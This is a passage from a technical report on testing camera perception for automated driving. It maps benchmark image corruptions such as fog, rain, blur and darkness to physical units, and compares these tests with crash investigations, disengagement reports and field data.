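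Fog chambers could help settle this, because researchers can photograph one scene in clear air and at several measured visibilities. Sakaridis and colleagues mention a small chamber, built to test drivers' reactions, that produces uniform fog at a stable visibility. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) describes a weather-chamber dataset that has detailed distance measurements but only four traffic scenarios. Researchers can therefore use a chamber to check the fog model, but four scenarios are too few to estimate a detector's accuracy across ordinary streets.

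### Depth-aware corruptions

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark of 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene. Its fog follows the standard model of fog. Its focus blur keeps either the near or the far part of the scene sharp, and its motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones. With a full 3D model of the scene, the benchmark can also move the viewpoint until one object hides another, which ImageNet-C cannot do.

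The benchmark's severity levels have no physical units, although the fog formula contains an attenuation coefficient, β. Kar and colleagues adjusted each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C until both had the same average structural similarity at each level. This makes the two benchmarks easier to compare, but it means the visibility at level 3 depends on the photographs. The main test images show building interiors, where distances are short. For an object 5 m away, transmission falls to 29 per cent only when visibility is down to 12 m.

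Kar and colleagues also applied the corruptions to ImageNet and MS COCO, using depth predicted by the neural network MiDaS. MiDaS estimates relative depth, not distances in metres, so the fog has no definite visibility until somebody supplies the scale. The program lets users set the strength, so a tester with measured distances could choose β to match a weather record instead of using the five preset levels.

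According to Kar and colleagues, these corruptions expose weaknesses in models similar to those found with photorealistic rendering. Both sets of images are synthetic, so the agreement supports using the corruptions as a less demanding substitute for rendering, but it doesn't show that they predict errors in real fog.

### Falling rain and water on the glass

ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions do not include rain. Tremblay and colleagues wrote a program that adds rain at a chosen rate, from 5 to 200 mm per hour, to clear photographs. Most drops are too small or too far away to see individually. At 50 mm per hour, only 1.24 per cent of them cover a pixel or more in KITTI's camera. The program treats the rest as a kind of fog with the transmission

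$$t = e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d}$$

where $R$ is now the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour. The paper does not state the unit of $d$, but it must be kilometres, because with metres a light rain of 5 mm per hour would limit visibility to about 3 m. The formula gives these values:

| Rainfall rate (mm per hour) | Visibility (m) | Transmission at 100 m (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,270 | 91 |
| 25 | 1,110 | 76 |
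| 50 | 700 | 65 |
| 100 | 440 | 51 |
| 200 | 280 | 34 |

Even the heaviest rain in the table obscures distant objects less than fog with a visibility of 150 m. The program also draws the larger drops as streaks. It calculates their paths from the car's speed, the exposure time and the camera's geometry, and takes their appearance from a database of rain streaks.

Tremblay and colleagues tested six object detectors on KITTI and six segmentation networks on Cityscapes. The detectors performed fairly well in moderately heavy rain but lost 12 to 30 per cent of their clear-weather accuracy at 200 mm per hour. The segmentation networks lost much more, almost 60 per cent in strong rain. ESPNet was among the three best segmentation networks in clear weather but lost 85 per cent at 200 mm per hour and came last. For two networks that estimate distance from a single image, the error rose roughly linearly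 with the rainfall rate and reached three times its clear-weather value.

The upper rainfall rates are extreme. Rain at 100 mm per hour would leave 10 cm of water in an hour, although Tremblay and colleagues call it a typical autumn shower. An operator should therefore give results at the upper rates little weight unless local records show that such rates are common.

Real rain did more harm than these results suggest. Tremblay and colleagues tested the detector YOLOv2 on real photographs from nuScenes, a driving dataset. In rain, its mean average precision fell by roughly half, from 32.5 to 16.3 per cent according to the paper's text, or from 24.7 to 11.1 per cent according to its table. The rain photographs show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain.

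The comparison is inexact because the rainy photographs show different scenes and the synthetic test used another dataset. But it suggests that rainfall rate alone is a poor measure of how difficult a rainy image is. The amount of water on the glass also depends on the car's speed, the wipers and the position of the camera. A camera behind a worn wiper in drizzle might have a worse view than one behind a good wiper in a downpour.

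Wet surfaces may matter too. Tremblay and colleagues used an image-generating network to make clear photographs look rainy, without controlling the amount of rain. YOLOv2 did about as badly on these images as on those with 100 mm per hour of rendered rain. Wetness may not be the only cause, because the network also blurred the whole image, probably because its training photographs contained drops on the lens. A physically defined scale does not guarantee a realistic image, since 67 people surveyed rated the images with a known rainfall rate as less realistic (0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the network's images (0.68) and real photographs (0.77).

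Spatter, one of ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions for tuning, is the benchmark's closest equivalent to water on the glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as rain or mud on the lens. In yamle's code, levels 1 to 3 add pale turquoise water and levels 4 and 5 add brown mud. The five levels therefore do not represent increasing amounts of one substance, and no physical unit could apply to all of them.

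Tremblay and colleagues could not compare their losses at each rainfall rate with losses in real rain because, in 2020, no dataset combined labelled images with systematic records of rainfall. They used each photograph's position and time to check its "rain" label against a weather database. The same method could give every photograph an approximate rainfall rate, although the intensity of a shower can change within minutes.

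### Motion blur

A camera's datasheet and the car's movement are enough to calculate the blur from a turn. If the camera rotates at $\omega$ degrees per second during an exposure of $T$ seconds and has $p$ pixels per degree, each point smears over

$$b = \omega\,T\,p$$

pixels. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view has about 32 pixels per degree. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the blur is 20 × 0.01 × 32 = 6.4 pixels. With an exposure of 33 milliseconds, as the camera might need at night, it is 21 pixels.

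ImageNet-C sets the blur directly in pixels. At level 1, yamle's code spreads each point along a line with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A steady rotation produces the same standard deviation if it smears the point over about 10 pixels. On the full-size image from this camera, that takes a turn of about 32 degrees per second with a 10-millisecond exposure. If a tester first shrinks the picture to 224 pixels across, as is usual for ImageNet, the same blur takes about 280 degrees per second, faster than a car turns in normal driving. A motion-blur level therefore has a physical meaning only for a known camera and image size.

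Camera rotation blurs near and distant objects equally, but sideways movement blurs near objects more. A cyclist who crosses the view at 5 metres per second moves 5 cm during a 10-millisecond exposure. In the same camera, this blurs the cyclist by about 9 pixels at 10 m and 2 pixels at 50 m. ImageNet-C applies one blur to the whole image, so it can imitate the blur from a turning car better than the blur from a passing cyclist. *Small Obstacle Avoidance Based on RGB-D Semantic Segmentation* (2019) makes the same simplification by applying a straight, uniform blur to training images for a moving robot. The paper justifies this by the robot's short exposure time and notes that motion blur is worse in poor light.

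### Blur from the lens

Lens makers often measure sharpness with the modulation transfer function (MTF), which gives the share of contrast that a lens preserves in stripes of different widths. MTF50 is the stripe frequency at which half the contrast remains, so a higher value means a sharper image. An MTF50 of 0.25 cycles per pixel means that half the contrast remains when a dark and a light stripe together cover four pixels.

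The defocus blur in ImageNet-C spreads each point into a disc with a radius of 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels. A disc of radius $r$ has an MTF50 of about $0.35/r$, so the five levels correspond to roughly 0.12, 0.09, 0.06, 0.044 and 0.035 cycles per pixel. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025) uses an MTF50 of about 0.06 to illustrate a poor lens and 0.25 for a good one. By this measure, level 3 matches the poor lens, and levels 4 and 5 are worse. Shrinking an image changes its sharpness per pixel, so these values are comparable only at the same image size.

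A single sharpness value does not describe the shape of the blur. Real lenses smear a point into streaks, comet-like tails or three-pointed shapes, often with coloured edges, and the shape changes towards the edge of the image. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, created OpticsBench to test whether these differences affect classification. It has four types of lens blur at five levels, each matched as closely as possible to ImageNet-C's defocus blur in MTF50 and other image-quality measures. They expect real blur to be smaller and treat these levels as an upper limit for a whole image, but note that real blur may degrade a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall by a comparable amount.

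The 2025 study ranked 72 ImageNet classifiers under each type of blur at level 4. Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and 0 if only half the pairs are. The average tau between the ranking under simple defocus blur and the rankings under the other types was 0.21, which means that about 60 per cent of pairs were in the same order. The table excludes networks with special robustness training.

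| Type of lens blur | Shape | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus with spherical aberration | round, with a halo | 0.36 | 68 |
| Astigmatism | stretched in one direction | 0.34 | 67 |
| Trefoil | three-pointed | 0.29 | 65 |
| Coma | comet-like tail | 0.06 | 53 |

A classifier's score under simple blur is therefore almost useless for predicting its rank under coma. Training results also indicate that the blur's shape matters, since networks trained on the four types of lens blur improved less on ImageNet-C's disc-shaped blur than on those they were trained on.

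For object detection, scores on clean images predicted the ranking on corrupted images much better. On MS COCO, the average precision of eight detectors fell from 46.8 to 25.7 with OpticsBench corruptions, but 26 of the 28 pairs of detectors stayed in the same order. The order is stable partly because the detectors differ widely in clean accuracy.

Müller and colleagues also used the designs of real lenses. They chose 100 of 718 photographic lenses to cover the range of sharpness evenly, then calculated the blur at five distances from the centre of the image. Testers can use the results to relate a lens's measured sharpness to a model's accuracy, but only approximately, because the researchers had to assume a pixel size and left out sensor noise, lens flare and the camera's own image processing. Because the lenses were chosen to be evenly spread, the sample also can't be used to estimate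 how common each level of sharpness is in cars.

A real lens can degrade detection much less than the corruptions in OpticsBench do. *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation* (2024) reviews a study in which simulating a simple three-element lens lowered average precision for detection on BDD100K from 61 per cent to between 54 and 55 per cent. This is a relative loss of about 11 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the detectors on OpticsBench.

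Newer work studies the variation between individual lenses. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* searches for the realistic lens blur that harms a given model most. *Parameterized Adverse Lens Corruptions to Probe Model Robustness to Optical Tolerances* (Bäuerle, Müller and colleagues, 2026) connects such blur with optical tolerances, the deviations from a design that a manufacturer accepts. A carmaker could use such a test to decide which lenses to reject, but a search for the worst case does not estimate how many manufactured lenses have that blur.

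### Darkness

ImageNet-C's brightness corruption adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the brightness of every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, so it never makes an image darker. Subtracting the same amounts would not reproduce night, which also changes the noise, the pattern of light and often the exposure time.

Light arrives as individual photons, and the random variation in their number is about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons by day varies by about 100, or 1 per cent. At night, the same pixel might collect only 100 photons and vary by 10, or 10 per cent. A program that divides the daytime image by 100 to simulate night gets the right average brightness but keeps the noise at 1 per cent instead of 10.

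The shot-noise corruption imitates this variation. In yamle's code, a white pixel receives an average of 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 photons at levels 1 to 5. If that pixel would normally receive 10,000, level 1 corresponds to 1/167 of the normal light and level 5 to about 1/3,300. The program leaves the average brightness unchanged, as if the camera had amplified a dark image. It omits the camera's electronic noise, which matters more when there are few photons.

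Street lamps and headlights also illuminate a scene unevenly. Light from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a pedestrian 60 m in front of the headlights receives about a ninth as much light as one 20 m away. An oncoming car's headlights may be bright enough to hide everything beside them. A program that darkens all pixels equally cannot create these differences. The contrast corruption cannot create them either, because it multiplies every pixel's difference from the image's average by the same factor, which falls from 0.4 at level 1 to 0.05 at level 5.

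Kar and colleagues reproduce parts of night conditions. Their low-light corruption darkens the image and then adds photon and electronic noise. Their other corruptions include ones that place new light sources in a 3D model of the scene, such as a flash at the camera's position, which resembles a car's headlights. A realistic night test would need to combine these effects with a longer exposure and its motion blur. Even then, a reading in lux, the usual unit of illumination, could not define a severity level on its own, because two streets with the same average illumination can have very different shadows and glare.

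### Which levels have a physical scale

The table summarises which corruptions testers can already express in physical units and what information they need.

| Corruption | Physical quantity | Does a mapping exist? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, standard model | visibility in metres | yes, for uniform fog by day | the distance of every pixel |
| Fog, ImageNet-C | visibility in metres | only for one object distance at a time | the distance of the object of interest |
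| Falling rain | rainfall in mm per hour | yes, but without a check against real losses at each rate | distances, car speed, exposure time and camera geometry |
| Spatter | share of the glass covered by water or dirt | no | photographs of wet and dirty glass with measured coverage |
| Motion blur | rotation in degrees per second | yes, for a turning camera | exposure time and pixels per degree |
| Defocus blur | MTF50 in cycles per pixel | yes for sharpness, not for the shape of the blur | image size and lens measurements across the image |
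| Shot noise | photons per white pixel | yes, without electronic noise | the sensor's normal photon count and amplification |
| Brightness, as a test of night | illumination in lux | no | positions of lights, scene geometry, sensor noise and exposure time |

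## Evidence from crashes, disengagements and fleet data

An operator can use weather records to estimate how often a car will encounter dense fog, but needs records of real driving to find out whether the car then fails to detect a pedestrian. Two US federal agencies publish such records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes.

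### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates a Tesla while the driver supervises. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a car using FSD entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. These crashes are unusually relevant to image tests because FSD relies only on cameras to see the road.

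By March 2026 the count was nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary phase, concludes that FSD did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In additional crashes revealed by Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is a perception error. The summary names glare and airborne obscurants without giving crash counts for each, so it cannot be used to rank hazards as WildDash does.

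The agency then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the more detailed phase that can precede a recall. NHTSA's opening summary of the analysis (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and lists six more incidents for analysis. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 12 August to answer 24 groups of questions. An October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists no recall or other outcome.

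The definition of the alleged defect also changed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined it as a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. The 2026 documents define it as a failure to detect that the system is in a degraded state and to warn the driver. A detector's accuracy on foggy images is much more relevant to the first definition than to the second, because a car that detects objects poorly in fog can still warn its driver in time. The negative test cases in WildDash are closer to the second definition, since a system earns credit for recognising that an image is unusable.

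A warning system also needs few false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor for 1 per cent of driving time, and a system raises an alert in 95 per cent of the poor minutes and 2 per cent of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes of driving, it raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones. Only about a third of its alerts are correct, so drivers may learn to ignore them. NHTSA asks Tesla for its counts of correct and false alerts, and asks why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

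The July letter also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for physical measures such as visibility range and fog density. These figures would be easier to relate to a crash than average precision. A car at 65 miles per hour needs about 100 m to stop, assuming a 1.5-second reaction time and braking at 7 metres per second squared. In fog with a visibility of 150 m, an object 100 m away keeps only about 14 per cent of its contrast. If the car first detects a stopped lorry at 60 m, it will hit the lorry unless it was already driving more slowly or can steer around it.

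The nine crashes offer little evidence about rain or darkness because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers can clear general rain and headlights can deal with darkness. But the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost more accuracy at night than in any other condition. An absence of night crashes from this list would therefore reflect the definition more than how well the cameras work at night.

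### Crossing trailers, a pedestrian and a chain

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida, drove under a semitrailer crossing the highway, killing its driver. The car was using Autopilot, an earlier driver assistance system with both a camera and radar. Tesla said that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. The NTSB's crash report describes clear weather, a dry road and the sun high behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. Tesla's account therefore points to low contrast between an object and its background, in what most people would call perfect visibility.

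Low contrast probably does not fully explain the crash. Habib's *Investigation PE 16-007*, the report of NHTSA's inquiry, states that the automatic emergency braking neither warned the driver nor braked, and that the driver took no action either. NHTSA's reconstruction found that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 m at the car's set speed of 74 miles per hour. In *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), NHTSA closed the inquiry without identifying a defect and noted that emergency braking systems of that period could not reliably handle crossing traffic. According to the trucking magazine Overdrive, the NTSB mainly blamed the car driver's reliance on the automation, but also found that the truck driver had failed to yield.

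A very similar crash happened in the dark three years later. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a crossing semitrailer at Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 in the morning, four minutes before civil twilight began. The weather was again clear, and the road had no street lights near the junction, but the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge. The driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact. Neither the collision warning nor the emergency braking activated.

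The Delray Beach crash happened in poor light, but a similar crash at Williston happened in bright daylight, which makes lighting a less convincing explanation. Both cars hit the side of a long trailer crossing their path, and this may matter more than the lighting. Two crashes involving different car models cannot settle the question. Both cars also had radar, so a fault in the camera image cannot be the whole explanation for either crash.

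In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a dark road. The car's radar and lidar detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The NTSB found that the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her previous path each time the classification changed, so it mispredicted where she was going. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also delayed emergency braking, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Testing only the camera's performance at night would have missed most of these causes.

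Driverless fleets have also had trouble with ordinary objects. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Such barriers are thin or partly transparent and cover few pixels in a camera image, but the cars also had lidar and radar. The type of object alone is not enough to tell whether the software missed the barriers or detected them and misjudged the risk.

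### Matching the cases to the two lists

The table assigns each case to the closest location in the CV-HAZOP model and to the closest of the 15 standard corruptions. These codings are this report's, not findings of the investigators, and other analysts could reasonably choose differently. The three conditions in the FSD investigation have separate rows because they involve different visual effects.

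| Case | Visual condition | Closest CV-HAZOP location and entry | Closest standard corruption | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSD, glare | strong light entering the camera | light sources: overexposure | none | perception, plus a late or missing warning |
| FSD, fog | contrast falls with distance | medium: optically thick medium | fog, but without the effect of distance | perception, plus a late or missing warning |
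| FSD, dust | airborne particles hide the road | medium: particles | fog, as a rough substitute | perception, plus a late or missing warning |
| Williston 2016 | white trailer against a bright sky, according to Tesla | single object: lack of texture | contrast, but over the whole image | possibly perception, plus braking design and supervision |
| Delray Beach 2019 | trailer crossing an unlit road before dawn | light sources: too little light | shot noise, but without the darkness | unclear, plus supervision |
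| Tempe 2018 | pedestrian with a bicycle on a dark road | algorithm: incomplete model of objects | none | classification, prediction, braking design and supervision |
| Waymo 2025 | thin chains and gates | single object | none | perception or planning |

The catalogue has a location for all seven rows, but the corruptions have counterparts for only four, all imperfect. Glare is the most important gap, because the regulator names it repeatedly and testing on ImageNet-C or Cityscapes-C could not have shown how FSD behaves in it.

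Other failures do not belong in the table. NHTSA is separately investigating FSD for breaking traffic law, with 58 incidents that include driving through red lights and on the wrong side of the road. The car may have missed the red light, or it may have recognised it and driven on. Only the first would be a perception error, and the incident count does not show which happened. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car at a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California. Digital Trends reports that the driver told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that its cameras had any difficulty, so the presence of flares and flashing lights is not enough to code the crash as glare.

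### Why a long list matches almost any crash

The Williston crash also fits other entries in the catalogue. The analyst could blame the bright sky (light sources), the trailer's similarity to its background (relations between objects) or software built to recognise lorries from behind (algorithm). The catalogue has 947 entries covering every stage from light source to algorithm, so someone who already knows about a crash can nearly always find an entry that fits.

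A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that each entry has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeming to fit a crash that it has nothing to do with, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one such match is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{947}\approx 0.99$$

for the catalogue, but only $1-(1-0.005)^{15}$, or about 7 per cent, for the 15 corruptions. The catalogue would therefore win a comparison of matches even if neither list had any predictive value. The real entries overlap, so the chances are not independent, but the longer list still has a large advantage.

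In a fairer test, one group could choose the 15 catalogue entries they expect to cause the most errors in a particular car, and publish the list before seeing any crash reports. A second group could rank the 15 corruptions from test scores, so that both groups have the same number of chances. Nobody had named glare or white trailers as more urgent than the several hundred other catalogue entries, so the matches with these crashes were not predictions, even though the catalogue dates from 2015, before any of the crashes.

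The test also needs comparison images. In the stereo experiment, Zendel and colleagues compared the outlined hazards with random boxes. An investigator could similarly compare frames from just before crashes with frames from uneventful drives by the same type of car, with the hazards labelled by people who do not know which frames are which. Suppose the labellers find glare in 6 of 20 crash frames and 2 of 20 ordinary ones. Glare would be three times as common before crashes, but Fisher's exact test, which calculates probabilities for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24. The FSD investigation has only nine crashes, and even twenty would be too few for a firm conclusion.

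A clear difference in the labels would not establish that glare caused the crashes, because a low sun often coincides with rush hour, when more cars are on the road. The investigator could reduce this problem by choosing ordinary frames from the same hour and type of road as the crashes.

The catalogue also should not be credited with discovering the problem of glare. Tesla developed a system to detect degraded visibility when it began to abandon radar in 2021, so its engineers knew that cameras could lose their view of the road. They needed to know how often the system would fail to detect this, and neither list contains that number.

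### Missing crashes and unknown mileage

Most of the nine FSD crashes came from reports under the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Reports can also be late, as when Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months afterwards, on 27 June 2024.

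Crash records also leave out errors that someone corrected before impact. If FSD has not detected a stopped car in the sun but the driver notices and brakes in time, there is no crash to report. Conditions that drivers recognise as dangerous may therefore look safer in crash records than conditions that take them by surprise. Crash counts also depend on the agency's rules. Its 2024 letter included crashes if FSD was active at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, while the 2026 letter uses 15 seconds.

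The greatest gap is exposure. Imagine that a fleet has 90 crashes, nine of them in glare, fog or dust. If the fleet drives 2 per cent of its miles in these conditions, its crash rate there is

$$\frac{9/0.02}{81/0.98}\approx 5.4$$

times as high as elsewhere. If it drives 10 per cent of its miles in them, the ratio is exactly 1, and the conditions make no measurable difference. NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by weather or light. Tesla could comply fully and still leave this ratio unknown. The regulator does not need the ratio to decide whether a warning system is defective, but a tester would need it to weight a benchmark.

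Small numbers also limit the conclusions about remedies. According to Tesla's analysis, an updated detection system may have affected three of the nine incidents. The nine are not a random sample, but even if they were, the true share could lie between about 7 and 70 per cent. The estimate also comes from the manufacturer, and a system that may have affected an incident would not necessarily have prevented it.

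### Disengagement reports

Disengagements are much more numerous than crashes. A disengagement occurs when an automated test car hands control back to its test driver or the driver takes over. Companies testing on public roads in California have had to report disengagements to the state, with a short description of each cause and the miles driven. The reports include many errors that a human corrected before they caused any harm.

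Google's first report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, attributes 119 of 341 disengagements (35 per cent) to a "perception discrepancy" and another 13 to weather conditions. If the software lost sight of a car in heavy rain, the event could belong in either category. A perception discrepancy could also arise at any of the seven CV-HAZOP locations, from the light source to the algorithm. Testers can learn from the report that perception was a frequent problem, but not whether to collect images of glare, hidden cyclists or wet roads.

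In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (2018), Banerjee and colleagues analysed records from several companies, covering 144 cars, about 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements, or one every 210 miles. They attributed 64 per cent of the disengagements to machine learning systems. That figure includes decisions and control, so it is not the share due to perception alone. The data also come from the early years of testing, when the cars disengaged far more often than a commercial service could tolerate, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

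Disengagement reports also depend heavily on company practice. A cautious test driver takes over earlier than others, perhaps before the software has made a mistake. If a company moves its tests from foggy San Francisco to a sunny suburb, its disengagements per mile may fall without any change to the software. Total miles driven allow some comparison, but these reports, like crash records, need the miles driven in each condition. More detailed labels would also help, such as whether the error was in perception or planning, which object the software missed, and what the light and weather were like. Companies could also keep the camera images so that others could check the labels.

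### Testing both methods on the same failures

None of the studies by Agnihotri, Zendel, Hu and their colleagues compared both hazard catalogues and image corruption benchmarks with the field failures of a single deployed system, so their results cannot show which method predicts such failures better.

A manufacturer with a large fleet could compare how well a corruption benchmark and a set of real images with hazard labels predict which conditions cause perception errors on the road. It would test one version of its perception software on both and use each set of results to rank conditions by expected errors. It would then release the same version and count confirmed perception errors per hour in each condition, including errors that drivers corrected. The better test is the one whose ranking agrees more closely with the fleet's. To check whether the tests also rank models correctly, the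 manufacturer would have to repeat this with several versions on similar roads.

Errors are hard to confirm because a camera-only car does not record the true position of every pedestrian, so a missed pedestrian leaves no obvious trace. The manufacturer could equip some cars with lidar as an independent reference, although fog and dust interfere with lidar too. It could also have people review the video after hard braking or a driver's takeover, but this would find few errors that nobody noticed. NHTSA asks for video, software versions and alert times for each relevant crash, which is enough to analyse individual failures but not to calculate how often they occur.

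### Adding field failures to a hazard list

Engineers can use a single well-documented crash even if it has no statistical value. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It applies, for example, when the sun blinds a camera that is working properly. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that can set off such a failure, and most visual hazards in CV-HAZOP could be triggering conditions for some system.

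The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers try to make the known hazardous scenarios safe and to discover the unknown ones. They cannot expect to find all of these before release, so the standard requires them to monitor the system in operation. When a failure occurs, they look for the triggering condition and check whether their analysis already includes it. If it does, they may have underestimated its frequency or effect; otherwise, they add it, assess the risk and look for related conditions. They then change the system, restrict where it may operate or improve its warnings, and test the result.

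After a crash in airborne dust, the team might find that the existing entry for particles in the medium has only test images of snow. It would collect images of dust at several densities, with and without a vehicle ahead, and test both detection and the warning. It might then apply the HAZOP guide words again to develop tests for failures that have not yet happened. "Faster" could suggest a dust cloud that appears too suddenly for the driver to react, and "where else" could suggest dust on the lens.

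Listing a hazard reduces the risk only after somebody has corrected the problem and checked the correction on the road. The FSD investigation shows how slow and uncertain these steps can be, whether or not Tesla follows the standard. Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and was concerned that even the updated system failed to warn drivers appropriately.

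Changing the list also makes coverage figures harder to compare. If a dataset contains 50 of 100 relevant hazards, its coverage is 50 per cent. If engineers then add 20 hazards from field reports, none of which the dataset contains, coverage falls to 42 per cent although the dataset has not changed. Anyone comparing two figures has to know which version of the list each one used.

Corruption benchmarks avoid this problem by staying fixed. Developers can run the same ImageNet-C test on a network from 2019 and one from 2026, and a difference in the scores cannot come from a change in the corruptions. If the maintainers added glare as a sixteenth corruption, a network with a mean corruption error of 60 per cent on the original 15 and an error of 100 per cent on glare would rise to 62.5 per cent, although the network itself was the same. A developer can keep the original score for comparison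 with older models and report glare separately, giving the test suite a new version number whenever field failures lead to another test.
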